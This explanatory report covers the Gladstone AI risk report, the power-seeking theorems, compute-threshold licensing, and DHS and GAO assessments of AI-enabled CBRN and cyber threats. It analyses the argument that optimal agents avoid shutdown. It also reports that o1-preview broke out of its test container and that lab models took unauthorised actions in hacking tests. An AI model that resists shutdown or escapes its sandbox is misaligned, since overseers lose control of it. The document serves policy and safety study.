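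Later events suggest the worry was real and perhaps widespread. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter is better evidence than anonymous quotations because its signatories can be counted, but it doesn't show how many people felt this way in 2023, when the models were far weaker, or whether the signatories are right.

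### The 4–20% estimates

The report's only widely quoted numbers came from experts at the labs, who were asked to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report warned that these estimates were informal and probably quite biased, but the warning was quoted less widely than the numbers. According to Krietzberg, Harris later wrote on X that only "5–10" people had answered and that the 20% was something of an outlier, though those working on the most advanced systems had given the higher figures.

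The question was also badly worded. A deepfake that swung a presidential election would arguably have global and irreversible effects, and so would a pandemic that killed a billion people. Two people who agreed on how likely each event was might still answer 20% and 4%, because the first was thinking of the election and the second of the pandemic.

For comparison, Fortune cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of advanced systems. Gladstone's lowest figure was almost as high as that 5%, even though it covered only 2024 and the survey's estimates were not limited to a single year. This makes sense only if Gladstone's respondents had milder disasters in mind or were far more alarmed than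 their field as a whole.

The year 2024 ended without any publicly known AI catastrophe. That counts against the estimates, but only slightly, since even a true risk of 20% leaves an 80% chance of a quiet year. Take someone who began 2024 undecided between two views, that the annual risk was 20% and that it was 0.1%. By the end of the year they should have given the higher figure a probability of

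0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.999) ≈ 44%,

down from 50%. A second quiet year at the same level of risk would take it to 39%. The small number of respondents and the vague question are much better reasons to ignore the estimates than the fact that nothing happened.

### A theorem about power

On loss of control, the Gladstone report acknowledged that there was "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. It relied instead on theoretical arguments, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and said that this approach had "significant limitations". The basic argument, given in a companion survey, is that a sufficiently advanced AI system would act to stay on because it couldn't work towards its goal if someone turned it off.

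The report's summary opens by saying that AI is creating new risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. The four references for this sentence are Gladstone's own companion survey, a tweet about malware by Jack Clark of Anthropic, Senate testimony by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a mathematical paper, which is the only outside research. The paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), proves a version of the argument that an AI system would have reason to avoid being switched off.

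"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The paper defines a state's power as, roughly, the most reward the agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. An agent therefore has more power when it could do well at a wider range of goals.

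In an invented example, a lunar rover can switch itself off for good, or it can drive on and park forever in one of three craters. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to these four endings in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Switching off gets the highest reward in six of them, so the optimal policy is to switch off. A crater gets the highest reward in the other 18, so the optimal policy is to drive on. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of the reward functions, although none of them gives any special value to survival. With 99 craters, the share would be 99%.

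Driving on also leads to more power. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the rover would get an average of 1/2 from switching off and 3/4 from the best of three craters. "Seeking power" here means only keeping the craters available.

Turner and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in any environment with the right kind of symmetry. If you take any set of rewards and rearrange them among the outcomes in every possible way, the action that keeps more options open is favoured at least as often as the alternative. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

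The theorem answers the common objection that people who expect machines to resist shutdown are just imagining them as human. The result follows from counting and does not depend on the rover fearing death. But the theorem falls far short of establishing the Gladstone report's claim about AGI.

Developers don't pick reward functions at random. An engineer who wants the rover to stop on command can assign the reward of 10 to "off". Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. The theorem counts the rewards someone could choose, but only the ones they will choose matter. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but replied that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. That may well be true, but they did not prove it.

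The gap between an optimal policy and a trained network is at least as serious a problem. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely. They stop long before its behaviour is optimal, and the procedure does not guarantee that the network will pursue the reward. It may instead have picked up habits, or goals of its own, that happened to score well in training. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are "rarely optimal" in complicated environments but expected their conclusions to generalise anyway. Turner later came to think that optimal policies were a misleading way to reason about trained systems.

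*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, closed part of this gap. Trained agents need not be even roughly optimal, and the sequel showed that many other ways of making decisions also produce a tendency to seek power, provided that changing a setting such as the reward can direct the same procedure toward different goals. The Gladstone summary cites only the earlier paper. Like that paper, the sequel counts possible goals, so it doesn't show which goals a real training run will produce.

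Avoiding shutdown is also a much smaller step than taking power from humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to hoarding resources, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Thorstad points out that money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the theorem would have to show that an AI system would want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

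Thorstad also objects that these models treat the AI as a wise fool, clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a system could understand why people object and still not care. Neither the theorem nor Thorstad's criticism settles whether developers can make it care, which is the alignment problem. The theorem therefore supports taking loss of control seriously as a hypothesis but provides almost no evidence about its probability.

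### Sceptics, and the authors' replies

Some critics agreed with the report's conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and already believed most of its warnings, thought the overall picture was right but that the report failed to convince an informed sceptic. Such a reader would assume that the three insiders cited on loss of control were the most worried of the 200 people interviewed, and would have expected quotations like theirs anyway. Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their lab was unprepared. He thought the report could still be useful to officials new to the subject, who would take it more seriously because a government had paid for it.

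David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". Bader liked the proposals to protect the AI supply chain, but he thought AGI was still a long way off and that there was some time to think. These views are consistent, because better security at the labs would be worth having even if AGI never arrived.

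Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the White House on technology in 2021, rejects the idea that AI poses an existential risk, or X risk. "There's no science in X risk," he said in 2023, before the report came out. He compared the belief to religious fervour and wanted governments to deal with the harms AI was already causing.

This verdict would be too harsh for the whole report, since a security team can test whether intruders can steal a file. It was more accurate for the claims about AGI, for which the Gladstone report acknowledged having no direct evidence. The evidence has improved since then. Fortune reported that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models took unauthorised actions during tests of hacking ability, some of which caused real harm. These incidents fall far short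 of the report's definition of loss of control, but researchers can study them without assuming anything about AGI.

Jeremie Harris, a co-author of the Gladstone report, told Egan that a growing body of evidence, including research published at leading AI conferences, suggested that AI systems could become uncontrollable above a certain level of capability. Krietzberg, who had read the full report, found that it mentioned such evidence without exploring it.

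Edouard Harris gave a better reply to the objection that nothing terrible had happened yet. He told TIME that people at the frontier compared their work to Russian roulette, in which a player survives one pull of the trigger and decides to pull it again. With one bullet in six chambers, a player survives the first pull five times out of six, so surviving once is weak evidence that the gun is empty. After fifty safe pulls, with a fresh spin each time, it would be reasonable to conclude that the gun was probably empty. A long record of harmless models should be reassuring in the same way, but only about models of similar ability, so it offers little reassurance about each new generation.

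## What did the Gladstone report recommend, and what became of it?

Harris and colleagues recommended that the US government license the training of the most powerful AI models and ban training above a higher level of compute. Both rules were part of a plan with five "lines of effort", which begins with steps the president could take alone and ends with international law. Congress had enacted neither the licensing rule nor the ban by early December 2026. The government later took steps that resemble some of the smaller proposals, but it often had other reasons for taking them.

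### The five lines of effort

The plan starts with interim safeguards, because AI might advance faster than Congress can legislate. Within one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to keep the government informed about the field, and a task force to oversee temporary safety and security rules for developers. It would also tighten controls on AI chips and the rest of the supply chain. The plan lists existing laws that might give the president the authority to do this, including the Defense Production Act, which allows him to direct private industry for national defence. It acknowledges that these laws might not apply, in which case the government would have to ask the labs to cooperate voluntarily.

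The report next recommends that agencies prepare for dangerous AI incidents by training their staff, agreeing on warning signs and writing contingency plans for particular scenarios. This is probably the least controversial part of the plan, since knowing what to do in an emergency is useful even if a government thinks one is unlikely.

The third line of effort is money for research, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI, along with safety and security standards.

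Congress would then replace the interim rules with permanent ones. A new Frontier AI Systems Administration would write rules and issue licences. Developers would owe a legal duty of care, and the worst violations would be crimes. TIME reported that publishing the weights of a powerful model could be punishable by jail. The government would get emergency powers, from suspending one company's licence to imposing a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the emergency did not justify the order.

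Finally, the United States would try to put the same safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, while America and its allies controlled the supply of chips. The government would also explore granting export licences only for chips with built-in monitoring, which could reveal a large training run. But China would have little reason to sign a treaty with countries that restrict its access to chips, and a treaty without China would leave one of the main competitors free of the safeguards.

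Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the question was how to introduce common-sense safeguards, and that the aim was not to stop AI development. That fairly describes most of the plan, but it is hard to reconcile with the numbers the report used to illustrate the licensing system.

### The compute tiers

The example sorts models into four tiers, mainly by the amount of compute used to train them.

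| Tier | Training compute | What the example would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 10²³ FLOP | no licence |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | a capability test, which can move the model to tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP | government permission, safety and security conditions, and secret weights |
| 4 | above 10²⁵ FLOP | no training for now, because of the risk of losing control |

The test in tier 2 was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. A model that scored 70% would count as tier 3 however little compute its developer had used. Developers in the lower tiers could choose to follow the tier 3 rules in exchange for protection from strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful.

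OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about twice the example limit, which would therefore have forbidden a model that had been on sale for a year. Google's Gemini Ultra was also over the limit. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, would have needed a licence.

One of the authors later said these thresholds only showed how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of rules, though many readers had taken them as a proposal. The author added that the field was moving too fast for any fixed number to stay useful for long. The plan's summary supports reading the thresholds as examples, since it leaves them to regulators. TIME also presented the limit as an example, though it put the limit just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. The authors may have been using a lower estimate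 of GPT-4's compute than Epoch's.

The correction answers the charge that Gladstone wanted to outlaw GPT-4, but Gladstone still wanted Congress to ban training above *some* level and to let the agency raise the limit once there was enough evidence of safety. A limit anywhere near the frontier of early 2024 would have stopped the leading labs from building their next models until the agency was satisfied.

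### Breakout timelines

Harris and colleagues borrowed their method for choosing thresholds from nuclear arms control, where "breakout" is the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. An AI breakout timeline is the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the current best. They illustrated the idea with a target of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent, under worst-case assumptions.

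The method begins with how much warning a government needs. If contingency planners say that they would need 18 months to respond to a rogue project, the regulator works out how many chips would allow someone to finish sooner, and restricts access to that many. The number of chips is

chips = training compute ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available).

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, could do 1.9 × 10²² operations in 18 months (about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds). Training a GPT-4 equivalent takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so doing it in that time would require about 1,100 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $33 million, which many companies could afford. A regulator that wanted 18 months' warning would have to track far more customers than the three or four leading labs.

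This is a better way to set a limit than picking a round number that sounds dangerous. But the answer holds only for as long as a GPT-4 equivalent takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that figure falls as researchers find better methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that each year the same performance takes a sixth of the compute. With chips of the same speed, that gives:

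| Years of progress | Compute for a GPT-4 equivalent | Chips to finish in 18 months | Time with 1,100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,100 | 18 months |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 185 | 3 months |
| 2 | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 31 | 15 days |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | 5 | 2.5 days |

The estimate could be quite inaccurate without changing the conclusion. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, then after three years 1,100 chips would still be enough to train a GPT-4 equivalent in about 20 days.

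### What this does to a fixed threshold

After three years of sixfold progress a year, training a GPT-4 equivalent would take slightly less than 10²³ FLOP, which puts it in tier 1 of the example. A model that was considered too dangerous to train in 2024 would therefore need no licence in 2027. Its developer wouldn't have to run the MMLU test, on which GPT-4 had scored far above 70%, because the test was only required in tier 2. Meanwhile, a developer who stopped at the 10²⁵ limit could build a model that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2024 methods, roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-4.

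Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. These models are far more capable than GPT-4 but used less than five times its estimated compute. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶, the level at which the October 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government, would already have missed them. Kaplan gives no lower bound, so it is unclear how many would have exceeded the 10²⁵ limit in Gladstone's example. He also wrote that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, which suggests that a regulator would need the developers' own records and is a reason to treat the GPT-4 estimate with caution.

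The action plan warned that controlling AI through compute might eventually become impractical. Its companion report, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), noted that a new algorithmic improvement costs nothing extra to apply once people know about it. A ban on large training runs would also give researchers a stronger incentive to find such improvements. The action plan suggested that the new agency could explore blocking publication of efficiency research, but conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unfeasible.

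Lowering the threshold every year would keep GPT-4 equivalents inside the licensing system, but by the third year the rules would apply to anyone who could run a handful of chips for 18 months, which is unrealistic to police. Compute limits look more useful for slowing the frontier than for permanently keeping a given capability out of circulation. The companion survey found that the compute behind leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold, effective compute grows about 24-fold a year. A hard cap would stop the growth in compute but not the gains in efficiency. It might slow those gains too if it limited experiments as well as final training runs, since Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

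### How people received the plan

The State Department did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. Greg Allen, who directed an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thought the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training runs above a compute threshold, though he was responding only to a summary of that recommendation. He pointed out that American policy used compute thresholds to decide which developers faced extra monitoring and rules, and he expected this to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock".

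So far Allen has been right, but the idea of a ban has become more respectable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed a call to pause advanced AI development. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

Allen questioned the proposal to outlaw publishing the weights of advanced models. He accepted that open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage, but asked whether developers would simply move to Europe. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* argued that open models could give the Defense Department more suppliers and better cybersecurity, and that limits on them might harm both.

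Edouard Harris told TIME that he and his colleagues spent a lot of time looking for a way to avoid this recommendation. They kept it because a published model's safeguards can be removed cheaply and its release cannot be undone. He told VentureBeat that open models help safety research, but the risks outweigh the benefits as models become more powerful.

Irreversibility is a good reason to test a model before releasing it, but it doesn't establish where a ban should begin. Harris acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure how dangerous someone could make an open model. DeepSeek's release of R1 has also strengthened Allen's objection, because an American ban would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing the model. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that reviewed open models in 2024, recommended that the government do more research and build its expertise.

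On competitiveness, Gladstone replied that the rules would leave most AI work alone, that some loss of speed was worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe, and that better security would stop rivals from stealing American models. The security argument is the most convincing, since a company gains little from being first if a competitor can copy the result. The first argument depends on where the thresholds are set. A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would not have affected most AI companies, but the few that gave the United States its lead would have had to stop. Gladstone also admitted in the plan that overregulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and so weaken American control of the supply chain.

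The Trump administration took the opposite position. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, called for removing regulatory barriers and quoted Vice President JD Vance's warning that "onerous regulation" would paralyse a promising technology.

### Which recommendations later appeared in policy?

Several of Gladstone's ideas were already government policy when the report came out. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and the October 2023 executive order had introduced compute-based reporting. Later administrations extended these policies, but they did not need Gladstone's recommendation to do so.

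The closest match to the proposed supply-chain controls came in January 2025. According to *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026), the Commerce Department created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration abandoned the wider rule that May. In June 2026 the president signed an order for cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release. The reviews are voluntary, so the order falls well short of licensing, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later without a review.

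Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive that looks more like Gladstone's emergency powers. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that the directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The department relied on export controls, so the government could interrupt access to a model without the new agency Gladstone had wanted. Gladstone's emergency powers would have come with a right to sue for losses.

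Other parts of the plan are still only proposals. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, and a call by leading scientists for a new international body. As of December 2026, neither a Frontier AI Systems Administration nor an International AI Agency existed.

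The clearest acknowledgement of Gladstone's work comes from an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) is a model bill with permits, hardware monitoring, liability rules and emergency powers. The group wrote that the bill "corresponds to" Gladstone's fourth line of effort and praised the report, but said it didn't agree with every suggestion. But it published the bill on the day Gladstone released the report, so the two probably developed side by side. Congress did not pass the bill.

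### From licensing to a race with China

A year later, the Harris brothers published a second report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), without Beall. It examined how the United States could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks, in a government-backed project. The brothers interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and former intelligence officers. The title page lists no government sponsor. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo) includes the brothers' statement that an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House, but that wouldn't show that anyone there agreed with it.

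The 2024 report treated a race among American labs as the main danger and proposed a regulator that could slow them down. By 2025, Harris and Harris were more concerned about a race with China. They argued that the labs were so insecure that China could steal whatever they built, so the United States had no real lead to protect. They wanted the country to secure its labs and data centres first, then stay ahead, partly by actively delaying Chinese progress, to give researchers time to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one.

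A former special forces operator who inspected a $2 billion data centre said that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. People who plan such attacks for a living are credible sources on this kind of vulnerability. Cheap additions to the building could apparently block the simplest attacks.

The claims about theft are harder to accept as stated. Harris and Harris wrote that, according to insiders, foreign states had regularly been stealing the weights of leading models. But the public cases they cite are phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. These are serious, but none is a theft of frontier model weights. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to extract American models.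 But the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the thieves could not reproduce the models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That sounds more like imitating a model from its answers than copying its weights, since a copy of the weights would work as well as the original.

Loss of control remained part of the argument. Harris and Harris described a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to retrieve text from a program that failed to start. The model found a security mistake by its testers, broke out of its software container and got the text another way. The brothers also reported, based on talks with 12 current or former lab researchers, that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10–80%. They saw no difference between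 the estimates of those with and without a financial stake in a lab, and took this as evidence against the theory that people exaggerate the danger to win favourable regulation. But with only 12 people split into two groups, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

Their case for a lead has a gap. A two-year lead leaves time for a one-year pause, but only if the leader pauses, and the 2024 report had explained at length why competitors don't. Harris and Harris wanted separate leaders for strategy, security and control to approve the riskiest training runs, and a way to halt the project. Those checks would help. But sabotaging Chinese projects could persuade China to hurry and retaliate. The brothers accepted that risk and replied that a private American lab close to superintelligence would provoke China anyway. They may be right, but sabotage could still increase the danger.

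### Beall's campaign

Beall's super PAC, Americans for AI Safety, aimed to raise millions of dollars and get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but no such federal law passed that year. In the May 2025 speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) divided the problem into two races. One is the contest with China for economic and military power, which Beall thinks America must win. The other is the race to build AGI, in which humanity as a whole could lose control.

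Several of Beall's proposals come directly from the 2024 plan, including a threshold above which nobody may publish model weights, early warning signs and much more money for alignment research. Beall also wanted classified tests for weaponization and loss of control, and would nationalize AI development as a last resort if AGI threatened the constitutional order.

By June 2025, members of Congress were discussing loss of control at a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Representative Jill Tokuda cited Beall's testimony that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Another member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values, but neither statement committed the government to anything.

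Beall and the Harris brothers now differ most over diplomacy. Beall wants a "grand bargain" with China because, he says, the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived". The Harris brothers reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. The brothers would consider an agreement only if the United States could verify it without trusting the other side, for instance with tamper-proof monitoring on chips, and they thought that technology was years away. The positions leave room for compromise, because governments could start negotiating while engineers develop the monitoring technology. If superintelligence arrives first, the United States will have to choose between a treaty it can't fully verify and no treaty.

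## How has the US government assessed AI's help to attackers at home?

While Gladstone was warning about AGI, the US Department of Homeland Security was studying the narrower question of how much AI could help someone attack the country. In April 2024 it sent the president a report on AI and CBRN weapons and published guidelines for protecting infrastructure such as dams and power grids. Congress's auditors later reviewed part of this work, and in 2026 they tested whether public chatbots would help plan an attack. These studies focus on misuse and contain little about loss of control. They agree that AI can make attacks easier, but none measured by how much.

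### The report on CBRN weapons

The October 2023 executive order on AI called for an assessment of the models that might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page response. According to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), the office consulted experts from across the department, the Department of Energy, private AI labs, universities and outside organisations that evaluate models. The labs knew their own models best but had a stake in any resulting rules.

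The office finished the report on 29 April 2024, and the department released extracts the same day. The full text did not come out until late June. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that presidential advisers had apparently made suggestions before then.

The report's main finding was that AI lowers the barriers for attackers. A chatbot can help someone without training find scattered information, understand it and work out why a step failed. The report concentrates on chemical and biological agents, which makes sense because a nuclear weapon requires material that is extremely hard to get, however good the instructions are.

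The department said that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving attackers' ability to plan and carry out CBRN attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). That cautious wording gives no probability. Barr (2024) was less cautious, writing for ABC News in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* that AI "will" make such attacks easier.

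The report also raised concerns about AI in combination with existing limits in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. For example, Congress had let the department's main programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse in July 2023, and no federal law required every company that makes DNA to order to check what its customers were buying.

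The report recommended building a consensus across government agencies. It also recommended a safe harbour, meaning legal protection, to encourage people to report vulnerabilities, as GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* explains. Without this protection, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot will help with a nerve agent has a reason to keep quiet about the result, because the test might break the company's terms of use or even the law. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary of homeland security, presented the report as a set of longer-term objectives that could guide later policy.

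The assessment did not settle how large the danger is. According to Digital Policy Alert, it noted that developers tested their own models in varied ways and that much of the relevant science is dual-use, with both peaceful and hostile applications. If one company counts how many dangerous questions its model answers and another asks biologists to grade the answers, the results can't show which model is more dangerous. Because the science is dual-use, a model that refused every question about viruses would also be useless to vaccine developers.

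### What would count as uplift?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra help that AI gives an attacker beyond what the same person could get from the internet, textbooks and other ordinary sources. A chatbot that explains how a toxin works provides no uplift if the first page of search results explains it equally well.

Controlled trials give the most direct evidence of how much AI helps attackers. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same task and internet access, and let only one group use the AI model. The difference between the groups' results is called the uplift. OpenAI published such a trial in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without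 it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A result that isn't statistically significant is easy to misread as evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with the internet alone, and 15 of another 100 succeed with both the internet and AI. The estimated uplift is 5 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14. The model could be useless, or it could more than double the success rate. Researchers would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 15%.

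A good score on a written plan also doesn't mean that the person could carry it out. Suppose that an attack has four stages, say planning, getting materials, production and delivery, and that a novice has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all four is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%.

If AI raises the chance of success at planning to 80%, the overall chance of success rises to 0.64%. The novice is then four times as likely to succeed but still fails more than 99% of the time. Whether that increase matters depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded.

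The same calculation shows why the department's case for closing gaps in the rules is strong, even though it could not say how large the uplift was. If tighter controls cut the chance of getting materials from 20% to 5%, the total falls back to 0.16%, which cancels the whole effect of the AI. Such controls would also stop attackers who never use a chatbot.

### AI in sixteen kinds of infrastructure

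The same executive order required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess within 90 days how AI might endanger it. American policy divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, including water, energy, hospitals, banks and dams. Nine departments and agencies share responsibility for these sectors. They wrote 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, and submitted them by the end of January 2024.

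The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave them three categories of risk to work with:

- attacks that use AI, such as a convincing fake message that tricks an employee into revealing a password;
- attacks on AI systems that run or support infrastructure, for instance by manipulating them into behaving harmfully;
- failures in design and implementation, where an AI system malfunctions or does something its operators did not intend.

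CISA combined the results, and the department used its analysis to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. It published the guidelines on 29 April 2024, the same day it released the CBRN extracts. MeriTalk noted that the releases met the order's 180-day deadlines.

The agencies found more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, from forecasting sales to detecting equipment faults. Most sectors had adopted it for work that was already partly automated. The agencies consistently expected attackers to use AI to expand and improve their existing hacking methods. They suggested mostly familiar defences, such as training staff, having people monitor automated processes and checking the data that goes into a model.

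The third category is the closest that these assessments came to covering loss of control. It would include a case where a utility's staff trust a faulty automated system for too long. But a model that escaped from its developer and broke into a power company would fit none of the categories well, because the first two assume a human attacker and the third is about AI that the sector has installed. This scope was reasonable for agencies responsible for dams and banks, but it means the assessments provide no evidence either way about the risk that most worried Gladstone.

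### What the auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared all 17 assessments with six steps it took from federal guidance on assessing risk. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, GAO concluded that none of the assessments had completed all six.

| Step | Assessments that fully completed it | The others |
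| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 did so partly |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 | none |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | none combined likelihood with size of harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

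The most serious gap was in the fourth step. Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm, but only one included any estimate of likelihood, and none measured both how likely an event was and how bad it would be. GAO did not name the agencies or sectors because the details might be sensitive.

An agency can't rank its risks without estimating how likely each one is. Suppose a water company could lose $2 million to fraud or $500 million to sabotage of a treatment plant. If the yearly chance is 60% for the fraud and 0.1% for the sabotage, the expected yearly losses are $1.2 million and $0.5 million, so the fraud deserves more attention. If the chance of sabotage is 1%, its expected loss rises to $5 million and the order reverses. An assessment that considers only the possible damage would put the sabotage first in both cases.

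The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data on such a new technology. The assessments were incomplete largely because most agencies had followed the department's own template, which did not ask them to estimate how likely a risk was, measure its level, or match their defences to particular risks.

An estimate of likelihood would probably have been useful for malfunctions, since a company can count how often a system makes mistakes. For a terrorist attack with a new kind of tool, an agency would have had to guess, and a guess in an official table can look more reliable than it is. But a wide range, or a plain statement that the likelihood was unknown, would still have given readers more information than a blank. The auditors checked whether the agencies had completed each step, so an agency could have satisfied them with a badly wrong estimate.

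CISA issued a better template in August 2024. It asked agencies to match defences to particular uses of AI and to put some numbers on the risks, such as percentages or rankings, but it still did not fully address likelihood. The department next published a framework of voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others, which Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* covered that November. The framework did not fully address likelihood either, and CISA officials told the auditors that it dealt with the level of impact but not with the chance of an event.

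### The annual threat assessments

The department also publishes a yearly Homeland Threat Assessment, a public overview of dangers from terrorism to drug smuggling. The 2024 edition, published in September 2023, treated AI as a tool for existing threats. The department judged that accessible AI tools would likely help America's adversaries spread more believable false information and carry out faster, larger and more evasive cyberattacks. The 2025 edition, published in October 2024, repeated the concerns about influence campaigns and hacking, and added that AI might spread knowledge useful for making new chemical or biological agents.

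The earlier edition's "likely" (55–80%) was more definite than the CBRN report's "may", but its forecast was easier to fulfill. Fraudsters and hackers were already using AI in 2023, and the forecast could come true without any single attack doing much damage.

### AI in cyberattacks

By November 2026, GAO had real attacks to study. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI has magnified the reach and impact of traditional cyberattacks, and that attackers have begun to use agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts.

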